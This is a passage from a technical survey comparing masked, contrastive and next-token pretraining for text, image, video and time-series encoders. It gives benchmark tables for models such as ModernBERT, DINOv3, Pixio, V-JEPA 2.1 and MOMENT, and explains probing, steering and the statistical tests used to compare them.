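|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110M | 84.7 | 76.3 | 36.7 |
| ModernBERT-base | 149M | 88.4 | 86.7 | 42.6 |
| Ettin | 149M | 88.9 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
| UltraBERT | 152M | 89.5 | 89.2 | 45.2 |
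| NeoBERT | 222M | 89.0 | 86.6 | 42.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 88.9 | 89.4 | 42.8 |
| LFM2.5-Encoder | 355M | 89.2 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395M | 90.4 | 89.8 | 45.2 |
| Ettin | 395M | 90.8 | 90.4 | 45.9 |
| UltraBERT | 380M | 91.0 | 90.9 | 47.7 |

RoBERTa-large dates from 2019, and the best encoder of similar size is now only 2.1 points ahead of it on GLUE. Retrieval scores have improved more, by 4.9 points. LFM2.5-Encoder, which *NeoMME* lists among the encoders converted from next-token models, has fewer parameters than ModernBERT-large and does better on retrieval, but worse on GLUE and SQuAD.

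UltraBERT trains on batches that mix texts with 5% of tokens masked, which suit classification, and texts with 50% masked, which suit retrieval. Park and colleagues found this difference between the tasks at every model size once training had run long enough, contrary to earlier evidence that larger models need higher ratios. UltraBERT also learned from a 1.3-billion-parameter encoder, so its lead doesn't come from its masking ratios alone.

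Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. ModernBERT-base leads BERT-base by 5.9 points on BEIR in this table, but by only 2.7 in an earlier comparison that Shtopko and colleagues cite. That comparison also includes DeBERTaV3-base, which was trained with replaced-token detection. It scored 20.2 on BEIR against BERT-base's 38.9, despite a strong GLUE score of 88.1. Shtopko and colleagues attribute the low BEIR score to the objective, which trains the last layer to predict only whether each token is original. Their own small encoder is also trained to reconstruct each token from two tokens around it, and it matches masked encoders of its size on embedding tasks. Retrieval is therefore worth checking separately when choosing replaced-token detection to save compute.

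For languages other than English, the main masked encoders are EuroBERT and mmBERT, which extends ModernBERT's design to more than 1,800 languages. In *BidirLM*, Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues (2026) converted Gemma3 and Qwen3, which are next-token models, into encoders. After fine-tuning on a multilingual benchmark, their smallest model matched mmBERT-base with 10% fewer parameters, and their 0.6-billion-parameter model beat EuroBERT's 610-million-parameter version by more than a point.

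### Embedding models and their leaderboards

MTEB, the most widely used ranking of embedding models, covers retrieval, clustering, classification and other tasks. Weller and colleagues noted in 2025 that its top models had at least 7 billion parameters and came from next-token models. They predicted that a 3-billion-parameter masked encoder would beat these models, but large masked encoders are scarce, so the prediction remains untested.

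Adapted models no longer have to be large. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that uses only 271 million parameters for text. The team took a pretrained Gemma 4 model, made its attention bidirectional and averaged its token vectors. They then trained it on 2.9 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, at first mainly to imitate the vectors of a larger embedding model. Because Gemma 4 and the larger embedding model both contributed so much, the results are weak evidence about which pretraining objective is better.

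Google skipped the masked phase between next-token and contrastive training. Whether that is wise depends on how the encoder will be used. Boizard and colleagues found that contrastive training alone beat masked training alone by over 13 points on MTEB, where the encoder stays frozen, but did worse on some tasks after fine-tuning. Masked training followed by contrastive training matched or beat either one alone on all their tasks.

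A model's rank also depends on the test. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) notes that MTEB combines scores on different scales, so the order of the models depends critically on how the scores are combined. On *ALEE* (2026), which tests whether embeddings detect small differences in meaning across languages, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding scored 0.801, while LaBSE, a masked encoder with roughly a tenth as many parameters, scored 0.879. LaBSE was trained on pairs of translated sentences, which probably suits it to this test.

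For most users, it is more practical to choose an existing model than to pretrain one. The natural starting point is an embedding model for search, or an encoder about the size of ModernBERT for classification with enough labeled examples. Pretraining from scratch makes sense mainly for languages or fields that existing models cover poorly.

### Why chat models predict the next token

Chat models have to generate text, and next-token prediction has a built-in order for doing so. It also reduces the computation needed for long answers. In a causal model, adding a token does not change the vectors of the earlier ones, so a program can store the intermediate results and process only the new token. In a two-way network every vector can change, so adding the 501st token means processing all 501 tokens.

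Next-token models also seem to gain more from large amounts of text. Park and colleagues tuned checkpoints of a 1.3-billion-parameter encoder and a 1.7-billion-parameter next-token model to answer multiple-choice questions. As pretraining continued, the next-token model kept improving after the encoder had stopped, though the two models differed in more than their pretraining objective.

In Ettin, Weller and colleagues gave their largest encoder extra next-token training. It then scored 18.9 on school mathematics problems, while the model trained on next-token prediction from the start scored 32.0. On a multiple-choice test, the converted encoder scored higher, at 37.0 to 27.0. Masked prediction has since also produced capable text generators, called masked diffusion models, but most chat models still use next-token prediction.

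### Where encoders remain in use

Encoders remain common where the output is a label, a score or a vector. Shtopko and colleagues list four uses: classification, finding names, reordering search results and retrieving documents for a chat model to read. Park and colleagues add filtering training text for large models and scoring answers for reinforcement learning. Weller and colleagues report that the original BERT-base was downloaded 90 million times from Hugging Face in March 2025.

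These jobs often involve running a model on every document in a collection, so cost matters more than versatility. Much of the saving from using encoders comes from their small size, but their design also helps. Okada and colleagues found that their encoders ran 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as next-token models of the same size and used nearly the same amount of memory.

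## What image encoders capture and how well they transfer

People often freeze an image encoder's weights so that one pass through it can serve several tasks, such as recognising objects and estimating depth. The original MAE was poorly suited to this. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy that He and colleagues reported in 2021 for MAE with three sizes of vision transformer (ViT), alongside the accuracy of the same networks trained on the labels alone.

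| Encoder | Parameters | MAE, linear probe | MAE, fine-tuned | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 86M | 68.0% | 83.6% | 82.3% |
| ViT-Large | 304M | 75.8% | 85.9% | 82.6% |
| ViT-Huge | 632M | 76.6% | 86.9% | 83.1% |

MAE scored 10 to 16 points higher after fine-tuning than with a linear probe. The gap was smaller for MoCo v3, the contrastive encoder, whose large version scored 77.6% with a linear probe and 84.1% after fine-tuning. MAE's lead after fine-tuning was wider on tasks that require a prediction for each part of an image. The large MAE beat the large MoCo v3 by 1.8 points on ImageNet, 4.0 on detecting objects in photographs and 4.5 on ADE20K, a test of dividing scenes into labelled regions.

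### Information that a weighted sum misses

A linear probe can miss information that the encoder holds. Suppose an encoder stores the brightness of a patch's left half as $a$ and of its right half as $b$, each −1 for dark or +1 for light. A patch has an edge in the middle when $a$ and $b$ differ. A linear probe computes the score $w_1a + w_2b + c$, and no choice of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ separates the patches with an edge from those without one.

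The scores of the two patches with an edge, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), add up to $2c$, and so do the scores of the two without one, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). So no weights can make the scores positive for both patches with an edge and negative for both patches without one. But a small nonlinear layer can compute $|a-b|$, which is 2 for an edge and 0 otherwise.

MAE's vectors seem to contain much information about objects that a linear classifier can't use directly. Retraining the large encoder's whole last block raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. When He and colleagues retrained only the half of the block that processes each vector separately and can't collect information from other patches, accuracy still reached 79.1%, so most of the gain came from rearranging information that was already in the vectors.

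### Local texture and global shape

In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined the encoders' internals to explain the gap. They mainly compared SimMIM with MoCo v3, using ViT-Base encoders pretrained on ImageNet. They repeated the attention measurements on MAE, BEiT, DINO and a variant of SimCLR, and found the same difference between masked and view-matching methods.

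Attention distance is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. A patch that gives half its weight to itself and half to a patch six places away has an attention distance of 3. In the later layers, MoCo v3 had a much larger attention distance than SimMIM, so it combined information from across the image while SimMIM mostly used nearby patches.

They also measured how much a patch's attention depends on which patch it is. If $q$ is the patch that attends and $k$ the patch it attends to, the normalised mutual information is

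$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and $H$ the entropy. The value is 1 if every patch attends only to itself, and 0 if all patches spread their attention in the same way. MoCo v3's later layers scored much lower than SimMIM's. Their attention maps showed nearly the same object outline whichever patch the researchers picked.

When attention is uniform, all patches attend to the same places, so the layer adds nearly the same vector to each of them. This helps distinguish images from one another, but not the patches within an image. For example, adding 5 to patches with values of 0 and 1 gives 5 and 6, which changes the image's average but not the difference between the patches. Uniform attention therefore helps a linear probe for the whole image, but not a task such as segmentation, which must label each patch.

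SimMIM's representations also contained more high spatial frequencies, which carry fine texture and narrow structures, than MoCo v3's, and high-frequency noise reduced SimMIM's accuracy more. SimMIM relied more on texture and less on shape than MoCo v3 when tested on images whose textures an algorithm had replaced, both with linear probes and after fine-tuning.

When linear probes were trained on each layer, SimMIM was more accurate than MoCo v3 in the early layers but less accurate in the late ones. SimMIM's accuracy fell towards its last layers, probably because they act as a decoder. Even SimMIM's best layer scored below MoCo v3's best.

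Park and colleagues also trained an encoder on a weighted sum of the two losses. Some mixtures beat both SimMIM and MoCo v3 on the linear probe and after fine-tuning. With 20% of the weight on the contrastive loss, the early layers behaved like SimMIM's and the late layers like MoCo v3's.

The finding about late layers has held up well. Yang and colleagues found the same decline in MAE's last blocks, even though MAE has a separate decoder. Van Assel and colleagues also measured larger drops for MAE under noise and blur, which is consistent with an encoder that depends on fine detail, since noise hides that detail and blur removes it.

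Whether masked encoders rely on texture is less settled, and may depend on model size. He and colleagues tested fine-tuned encoders on sketches, which have little texture. At the base size, which Park and colleagues studied, MAE scored 34.5% and a network trained only on labels scored 35.6%. At the huge size, MAE scored 49.6% and the supervised network 38.0%. Because He and colleagues compared MAE with supervised training rather than contrastive learning, their result doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' finding, but it shows that a large masked encoder can recognise shapes well. Kong and colleagues' measurements also suggest that masked encoders can learn to use shape, since MAE's shape bias nearly doubled when they raised the mask ratio from 10% to 75%.

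### What DINOv2 and DINOv3 take from masked prediction

Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, which Yang and colleagues call the usual choice for ready-made encoders, also mix the two approaches. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, train on three losses, following DINOv2:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}}$$

DINOv3 combines the DINO, iBOT and KoLeo losses. For the DINO loss, each image is cut into two large and eight small crops, and the student's output for one crop has to match a slowly updated teacher's output for another. The iBOT loss is masked prediction with a latent target. The KoLeo loss spreads the representations of different images apart. MAE and DINOv3 both use masks, so a comparison between them tests pixel targets against latent targets plus an image-level loss.

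Combining the losses did not fully protect the patch vectors. In long training runs, ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps and, in the model with 7 billion parameters, eventually fell below its early level. The patch vectors grew more similar to the class token and to vectors from unrelated parts of the image. This looks like what Park and colleagues saw in contrastive encoders, where patches became less distinct from one another. Siméoni and colleagues likewise describe the image-level loss as coming to dominate.

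Their remedy, Gram anchoring, preserves the similarities between patches. Let $X_S$ hold the student's patch vectors for an image, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ those of an earlier version of the teacher. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \big\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \big\rVert_F^2$$

where the double bars with $F$ mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each entry of $XX^\top$ is the similarity of two patches. If two patches were at right angles in the earlier model and are now 60 degrees apart, their similarity has risen from 0 to 0.5. It appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is 0.5. Turning all the vectors together costs nothing, which leaves the student free to go on learning.

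Siméoni and colleagues added this loss after a million steps, and segmentation improved markedly within the next 10,000 steps. Anchors from steps 100,000 and 200,000 worked about equally well, but one from step 1,000,000 did harm because its patch vectors had already degraded.

### Pixio against MAE and DINOv3

Pixio, the enlarged MAE from December 2025, tests how well pixel targets work without an image-level loss. The table compares frozen encoders. For depth and segmentation, a trained network called a DPT head takes vectors from four stages of the encoder as input. Lower values are better for depth.

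| Test | MAE, 631M | DINOv3, 841M | Pixio, 631M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth error, indoor scenes (NYUv2) | 0.465 | 0.320 | 0.268 |
| Depth error, driving scenes (KITTI) | 2.740 | 2.386 | 2.210 |
| Segmentation, everyday scenes (ADE20K) | 37.6 | 52.3 | 53.6 |
| Segmentation, satellite images (LoveDA) | 50.2 | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| Robot learning, average of four benchmarks | – | 75.3 | 78.4 |

Pixio's lead is large in depth estimation but small in segmentation. The segmentation lead disappears when a linear classifier replaces the DPT head, with DINOv3 scoring 50.3 on ADE20K and Pixio 50.2. Pixio is still a clear improvement on the original MAE. Its frozen encoder scores 53.6 on ADE20K, the same as MAE's large encoder scored in 2021 after fine-tuning, although the two tests used different heads.

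In the robot tests, a small network uses the encoder's vectors to choose movements in simulated tasks. Pixio beat DINOv3 on three of the four benchmarks and trailed it by a point on the fourth. R3M, a much older encoder designed for robots, averaged 77.2, which is 1.2 points below Pixio. Without error bars, that gap is weak evidence that Pixio is better.

Pixio's encoder also did well as a starting point for further training. In a system that reconstructs a 3D scene from two photographs, it scored 80.5 for locating the camera indoors, compared with 68.5 for DINOv3. This is surprising because Pixio trains on one view of each image at a time, while DINOv3 compares several.

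Pixio's results on driving scenes were mixed. It had the lowest error on KITTI when its depth head was trained on KITTI. But when Yang and colleagues trained whole networks on synthetic images and tested them on unseen data, Pixio's depth estimates were approximately right for 93.4% of KITTI's pixels, against 94.0% for DINOv3 and 94.6% for the largest DINOv2. They attribute this to training data, since DINOv2's included more than a million street-level photographs.

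Pixio also scores lower than DINOv3 on ImageNet with a linear probe, though the gap is much smaller when the last block is fine-tuned too. Yang and colleagues point out that ImageNet photographs make up 10% of DINOv3's training, while Pixio's training did not deliberately include them.

### What the data and the teacher contribute

Pixio's training set starts with 2 billion images from the web, many of them product photographs or pages of text. One filter uses an earlier Pixio model's loss to measure how hard each image is to reconstruct. It keeps an image if the loss is above a random number between 0 and 1, so an image with a loss of 0.6 is three times as likely to stay as one with a loss of 0.2. Another filter removes images with little variety of colour, which are often text.

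Yang and colleagues trained the same network on five sets of images, showing it 5 billion examples each time.

| Training images | ImageNet k-NN | Indoor depth error | ADE20K, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 1.3 million | 77.2% | 0.395 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 75.2% | 0.360 | 44.8 |
| YFCC, 99 million | 59.2% | 0.345 | 44.6 |
| Web images, 2 billion, unselected | 54.2% | 0.351 | 44.7 |
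| Web images, 2 billion, with sampling and filter | 59.5% | 0.321 | 46.8 |

Sampling and filtering improved every score. Varied data helped most with depth estimation, but ImageNet accuracy was 18 to 23 points higher after training on ImageNet-1K than after training on web images. An encoder's k-NN score on ImageNet therefore reflects its training data as much as its quality.

But ImageNet photographs don't explain most of DINOv3's lead in classification. In a shorter trial, Siméoni and colleagues trained on raw web images alone and reached 80.1% k-NN accuracy, compared with 84.6% for their full mixture. The 80.1% is 26 points above Pixio's score on unselected web images. The two trials used different images and probably networks of different sizes, but the gap is wide enough that the image-level loss is a more likely cause than the choice of photographs.

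Even with more data, the original MAE design performed worse than Pixio. Trained on the same selected web images, it had a k-NN accuracy of 37.9%, a depth error of 0.392 and an ADE20K score of 37.2. The difference from the last row of the table is due to Pixio's larger mask blocks, deeper decoder and extra class tokens.

The rest came from distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Yang and colleagues first trained a 5.4-billion-parameter encoder to predict pixels, showing it 20 billion examples. They then trained smaller students to match its vectors, and the Pixio encoder compared with DINOv3 is one of these students. It learned from a latent target with half of the image patches hidden, but the large encoder that produced the target had learned from pixels.

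Pixio's encoder is the student of a larger model. This matters more for the comparison with MAE, which had no teacher, than for the comparison with DINOv3, whose 841-million-parameter version is also a student of a larger model. An encoder of the same size as Pixio's student, but trained directly on pixels, had a depth error of 0.321, almost identical to DINOv3's 0.320. Pixio's lead over DINOv3 therefore depends on the larger teacher and the longer training behind it.

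### Boundaries as targets

A 2026 result changes the ranking for depth again. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, added a geometric target to the DINO and iBOT losses. A network can infer a hidden patch of plain wall from its neighbours, but not the exact place where the wall meets a window. Their method therefore concentrates on such boundaries:

1. The teacher predicts line segments along the boundaries in the whole image. A small frozen network that detects corners helps it from the start, when the teacher is still untrained.
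2. A statistical test discards segments that could have arisen by chance.
3. The program hides every patch that a remaining segment crosses, in addition to a random mask.
4. For points in these patches, the student predicts the distance to the nearest segment and three angles that locate it. It also predicts the teacher's usual output.

The student chooses among bins of distances and angles instead of predicting exact values. Fu and colleagues found that predictions of exact values drift and collapse when a teacher and student learn together, whereas predicting bins allows the same safeguards as DINO's loss.

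They tested each part on ImageNet-1K with a large encoder. In the table, accurate depth means a prediction within 25% of the true distance.

| Training | ImageNet k-NN | Pixels with accurate depth | Indoor depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO and iBOT losses | 81.6% | 81.4% | 0.474 |
| Boundaries hidden, usual target only | 81.4% | 81.2% | 0.481 |
| Boundaries hidden, geometric target only | 81.8% | 84.4% | 0.446 |
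| Boundaries hidden, both targets | 82.0% | 84.7% | 0.443 |
| Both targets and newer position vectors | 82.4% | 84.9% | 0.440 |

Masking boundaries brought no improvement until the student also had to predict their geometry. This supports the doubts about guided masks, because the improvement depended on the prediction target rather than on which patches were masked. Half of the gain in k-NN accuracy comes from the newer position vectors, which are unrelated to boundaries.

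The full-size model, LingBot-Vision, has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 161 million images. It beat the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 on NYUv2 depth, but Fu and colleagues selected most of the training images for their similarity to existing datasets, including NYUv2. That selection weakens their claim that the result proves the objective matters more than the amount of data. The ImageNet-1K comparison is firmer evidence for the geometric target, because every model in it was trained on the same images.

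Depth errors from different papers are not comparable. With a linear head, Yang and colleagues measured an error of 0.559 for DINOv3 on NYUv2. Fu and colleagues measured 0.474 for their much smaller baseline, which was trained only on ImageNet. The set-ups must differ, so we cannot tell from these figures whether LingBot-Vision is better than Pixio.

### Where more images stop helping

Encoders trained to predict pixels can also miss small differences that a task depends on. *DIME* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pretrained MAE on face photographs and fine-tuned it to detect movements of individual facial muscles. Increasing the pretraining set from 6 million to 20 million photographs raised its F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, by only 0.5 points.

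They trace the plateau to the squared-error loss. Suppose a raised corner of the mouth explains 1% of the variance in a normalised patch, and pose, lighting and the person's identity explain the rest. A network that ignores the mouth movement adds only 0.01 to its loss. Training on more photographs mainly helps it predict pose, lighting and identity.

DIME reconstructs two photographs of the same person, each from its own visible patches. An extra loss compares the difference between the two reconstructions with the true difference between the photographs. Subtracting one image from the other largely removes the person's identity, and the loss measures only the direction of the difference, so a slight movement counts as much as a large one. With the same increase in photographs, DIME gained 5.9 points. The method requires knowing which photographs show the same person, but it could suit other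 data in which small changes matter, such as repeated scans of one patient.

### Motion in video

A video encoder has to capture how things move as well as what they look like. VideoMAE applied MAE's pixel target to video in 2022. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, which predicts the vectors that a slowly updated teacher network produces for the hidden parts of a clip. With frozen weights, V-JEPA scored 81.9% on Kinetics-400, an action-recognition test, and 72.2% on Something-Something-v2, where the motion matters more than the objects. Its developers found that large image encoders fall short on motion tasks like the second.

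Linear probes in *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) show what each encoder captures. SigLIP, the first encoder in the table, learned from images and captions.

| Frozen encoder | Forwards or backwards | Speed | Direction of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 65.3% | 73.5% | 97.4% |
| VideoMAE | 65.1% | 76.8% | 95.7% |
| V-JEPA | 80.8% | 81.2% | 98.8% |

VideoMAE was no better than an image encoder at detecting whether a clip ran forwards or backwards. The last column is uninformative because an object's position at the start of the clip is enough to determine the answer. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites another probing study in which prediction, rather than reconstruction, made video representations informative about actions.

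V-JEPA 2 extended the method to more than a million hours of internet video, and a version trained further on actions could plan a robot's movements. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that V-JEPA models have no pixel decoder, so researchers can't inspect a reconstruction to see what the encoder has learned and have to use probes instead.

V-JEPA 2 was good at recognising actions but poor at describing individual patches. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, suspected that this was because the loss covers only hidden patches. The encoder is then free to store information about the whole scene in the vectors of visible patches. They added a loss on the visible patches, then made several further changes, each added to the previous ones. The model in the first row has 300 million parameters. ImageNet and action scores come from attentive probes, and the others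 from linear probes.

| Change | ImageNet | Something-Something-v2 | Indoor depth error | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 82.2% | 72.8% | 0.682 | 22.2 |
| Loss on visible patches | 72.6% | 62.5% | 0.474 | 33.8 |
| Loss at several layers | 80.8% | 72.1% | 0.463 | 38.6 |
| More images | 81.6% | 72.6% | 0.418 | 40.8 |
| Separate input layers for images and video | 81.6% | 72.6% | 0.415 | 41.4 |
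| Larger model, 2 billion parameters | 84.8% | 76.1% | 0.365 | 47.1 |
| Final phase at higher resolution | 85.5% | 77.7% | 0.307 | 47.9 |

The loss on visible patches improved depth estimation and segmentation but lowered recognition by about 10 points. Applying the loss at several layers recovered most of that drop, and increasing scale then improved all three.

Yang and colleagues tried the same idea with pixels, and Pixio got substantially worse. The type of target probably explains the difference. The network can copy a visible patch's pixels straight from its input, but copying is not enough to predict the teacher's vector for that patch, which also contains information from parts of the clip that the student can't see. The weight of this loss still matters. When Mur-Labadia and colleagues gave visible patches the same weight as hidden ones, action recognition fell to 51.1%.

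Better patch vectors also helped real robot arms grasp objects in an unfamiliar setting, where their success rate was 20% higher with V-JEPA 2.1 than with V-JEPA 2.

Other recent video methods predict pixels first and representations later. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to predict pixels, freezes it, and trains a student to predict the encoder's vectors. It reports state-of-the-art results with frozen weights and doesn't need a slowly updated teacher. *InternVideo-Next* (2026) also has two stages, the first of which uses a diffusion decoder to generate the pixels. *LayerLock* (2025) freezes the network's layers one after another during training and moves the target from shallow features to deeper ones, which improved both pixel and latent prediction. Together with Pixio's distillation, these results suggest that a method can use both pixel and latent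 targets.

A model can predict well without learning physics. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) examines models that predict the representation of the next single frame. Two balls that pass the same point in opposite directions look identical at that moment, so the target is the same for both. The paper proves that such a target cannot identify velocity, whatever the encoder, and proposes also predicting a second vector that records the change between frames. V-JEPA's teacher processes a whole clip, so its targets can include motion and the proof doesn't apply to them. Models with single-frame targets need to be probed for speed.

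### Matching the pretraining and the test to the task

The table lists a sensible first choice for each task. Where two options appear, the published results are too close, or too hard to compare, to pick one.

| Task | Pretraining to try first | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, with enough labels to fine-tune | Masked prediction of pixels, as in MAE | Fine-tuning, compared with the same network trained from scratch |
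| Classifying or searching images with a frozen encoder | Image-level and masked latent losses, as in DINOv3 | k-NN and a linear probe, on images from outside the training set |
| Estimating depth or reconstructing scenes | Pixio or LingBot-Vision | One depth head for all frozen encoders, on scenes from the intended setting |
| Segmentation | DINOv3 or Pixio | A linear classifier on each patch, then a larger head |
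| Detecting small changes between similar images | Paired reconstruction, as in DIME | Fine-tuning after pretraining on two or more amounts of data |
| Recognising actions and motion | Latent prediction on video, as in V-JEPA 2.1 | An attentive probe, plus probes for speed and for reversed clips |
| Controlling a robot | Pixio for single images, V-JEPA 2.1 for planning from video | Success rate on the robot's own tasks, over several training runs |

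## What time-series encoders capture and how much pretraining adds

Time-series values share less meaning across datasets than words or pixels do. The word "dog" means much the same in every English text, and a pixel value describes brightness in every photograph, but a reading of 70 could be a heart rate, a temperature or a share price. An encoder pretrained on many kinds of time series therefore has to rely mostly on the shape of the curve.

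The same shape can also mean different things at different sampling rates. MOMENT, the family of masked models by Goswami and colleagues, takes 512 readings as input. At one reading per hour, the input covers 21 days, and a daily cycle repeats every 24 readings. At one reading per minute, it covers eight and a half hours, which is less than one daily cycle. MOMENT receives no information about the sampling rate, because many datasets do not include it.

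Records also differ in how many variables, or channels, they contain. MOMENT encodes each channel separately with the same weights, and the user combines the resulting vectors. Averaging them removes the information about which channel each curve came from, so a record in which heart rate rises while movement falls has the same average as one with the two curves swapped. Placing the vectors side by side keeps that information, but the classifier must then learn how the channels relate from the labelled examples alone.

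### What MOMENT's representations contain

Goswami and colleagues generated sine waves, varied one property at a time and plotted MOMENT's representations in two dimensions. The plots suggest that the representations reflect trend, amplitude, frequency and phase. The representations do not distinguish a series from a copy shifted up or down, because MOMENT normalizes each series by its mean and standard deviation.

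This rescaling turns heart rates of 60, 70 and 80 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. It gives the same values for 160, 170 and 180 and for 50, 70 and 90, so it removes both level and amplitude. The rescaled series can show amplitude only relative to something else in the series, such as noise of a fixed size. If a task depends on absolute level or amplitude, the classifier should receive each series' mean and standard deviation along with its representation.

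Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, located such properties inside the network. They generated straight lines and sine waves, trained a linear classifier on every patch at every layer of MOMENT's largest model, and measured how well the two classes separated:

$$\frac{(\mu_s-\mu_c)^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_c^2}$$

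Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the mean and variance for sine waves, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are those for lines. For example, means of 0 and 3 with variances of 1 give a ratio of 4.5. The classes separated clearly only at certain layers and patches. The first and last patches were enough to tell a rising trend from a falling one, but telling a sine wave from a line required the whole series. The researchers found no specific location where amplitude was encoded, and they suggest this is because of the rescaling.

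They then changed the model's output by changing its internal vectors, a technique called steering. For each layer $i$, they took the median vectors for sine waves, $M_{i,s}$, and for lines, $M_{i,c}$, and added the difference to the vectors of a new series:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \lambda\,(M_{i,s}-M_{i,c})$$

With $\lambda = 1$, MOMENT reconstructed a flat line as a wave. Adding a mixture of the vectors for waves and rising trends produced a rising wave. The change had to cover all patches, since changing only one did not work.

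Unlike a probe, steering tests whether the network uses the information. But a wavy output from the flat line is unsurprising, because the flat line's vectors are already close to $M_{i,c}$, so adding the difference at full strength gives roughly $M_{i,s}$, the typical vectors for a wave. An experiment on real heart recordings is more convincing, because heartbeats vary more than flat lines. There, steering turned series that a classifier labelled as normal heartbeats into series that it labelled as abnormal.

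Many of the large model's layers also produce very similar representations. Wiliński and colleagues identified blocks of such layers and removed the inner layers of each block. After fine-tuning for forecasting, the smaller model had a squared error of 0.388 on one set of electricity-transformer readings and 0.152 on weather data, compared with 0.385 and 0.153 for the full model. Memory use fell by more than half. Forecasting after fine-tuning therefore depends little on a large share of the pretrained layers.

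### Which properties a linear probe can read

In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) probed MOMENT and Chronos, a model that turns readings into tokens and learns to forecast them. They generated series with seven kinds of structure and trained linear probes to predict each series' parameters, such as the slope of a trend.

Slopes, sudden shifts in level and how each reading depends on the one before were easy to recover, in most cases by the second layer. Changes in variance became easier to recover in deeper layers. Frequency and time-warping, in which a wave speeds up and slows down, were the hardest to recover.

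This ranking partly reflects the properties themselves. The best-fitting slope is a weighted sum of the readings, so a linear probe could compute it from the raw series. A linear probe couldn't compute frequency this way, because shifting a wave by half a cycle reverses the sign of every reading. The probe's scores for the two waves therefore average to its constant term, whatever the frequency. An encoder has to transform the readings nonlinearly before a linear probe can recover the frequency.

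Chronos gave lower probe errors than MOMENT on all seven kinds of structure. This is weak evidence against masked prediction, because the two models also differ in their training data, their design and how they represent readings.

Real records mix several kinds of structure. Pandey and colleagues trained probes on series with one kind and tested them on mixtures, and the errors rose. Yet in Chronos, the representation of a mixture was close to the sum of the representations of its parts, with cosine similarities near 1 in most layers. The two findings are compatible. If a probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ reads the first property correctly from $e_1$, then on the sum it outputs

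$$w^\top(e_1+e_2)+b = (w^\top e_1+b) + w^\top e_2$$

The last term is an error that disappears only if the second part has no component along $w$. Training the probe on mixtures could teach it to avoid such directions. A high cosine similarity does not prove that the model keeps the parts separate, because it can also arise when all representations share a large common component.

Probing an untrained network of the same design would show how much of this information comes from pretraining. Researchers have made that comparison for classification.

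### Testing pretrained weights against random ones

*Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026) compared seven pretrained models with copies of the same networks with random weights, using the 30 multichannel classification datasets in the UEA archive. Some datasets did not run on some models, so each model was tested on 26 or 27 datasets, for 183 comparisons in total.

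For each dataset, they computed representations with the frozen network and trained four classifiers on them, two linear and two nonlinear. They did the same for five copies of each network with random weights, then averaged the results over classifiers and copies. Only the encoder's weights differed.

| Model | Pretraining | Pretrained | Random | Mean gain in points (95% interval) | Wins, ties, losses | p-value | After Holm correction |
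|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-Small | Masked prediction | 70.3% | 68.0% | 2.29 (−1.20 to 5.46) | 21, 1, 4 | 0.011 | 0.066 |
| MOMENT-Base | Masked prediction | 69.8% | 68.4% | 1.43 (−2.02 to 4.67) | 17, 0, 9 | 0.143 | 0.233 |
| MOMENT-Large | Masked prediction | 70.2% | 68.4% | 1.76 (−1.73 to 4.82) | 16, 0, 10 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| Mantis | Contrastive | 72.8% | 70.2% | 2.56 (−0.29 to 5.45) | 18, 1, 7 | 0.053 | 0.210 |
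| MantisV2 | Contrastive | 72.1% | 69.5% | 2.58 (0.16 to 5.08) | 16, 0, 10 | 0.116 | 0.233 |
| UniTS | Several tasks | 65.1% | 62.8% | 2.24 (0.80 to 3.83) | 18, 1, 8 | 0.021 | 0.107 |
| NuTime | Matching a slow teacher | 62.6% | 57.4% | 5.19 (2.80 to 7.85) | 21, 0, 5 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |

Pretraining raised average accuracy for every model, but the mean gain over all 183 comparisons was only 2.58 points. The gain did not grow with MOMENT's size, although Goswami and colleagues found that larger MOMENT models reach a lower training loss.

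The Holm correction adjusts p-values for the number of tests. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^7$, or 30%. The correction sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by 7, the next by 6 and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. MOMENT-Small has the second-smallest p-value, so its 0.011 becomes 0.066, just above the 5% threshold. MOMENT-Base has the largest, 0.143, which is multiplied by 1 and then raised to 0.233 to match the value before it. Only NuTime's gain remains significant.

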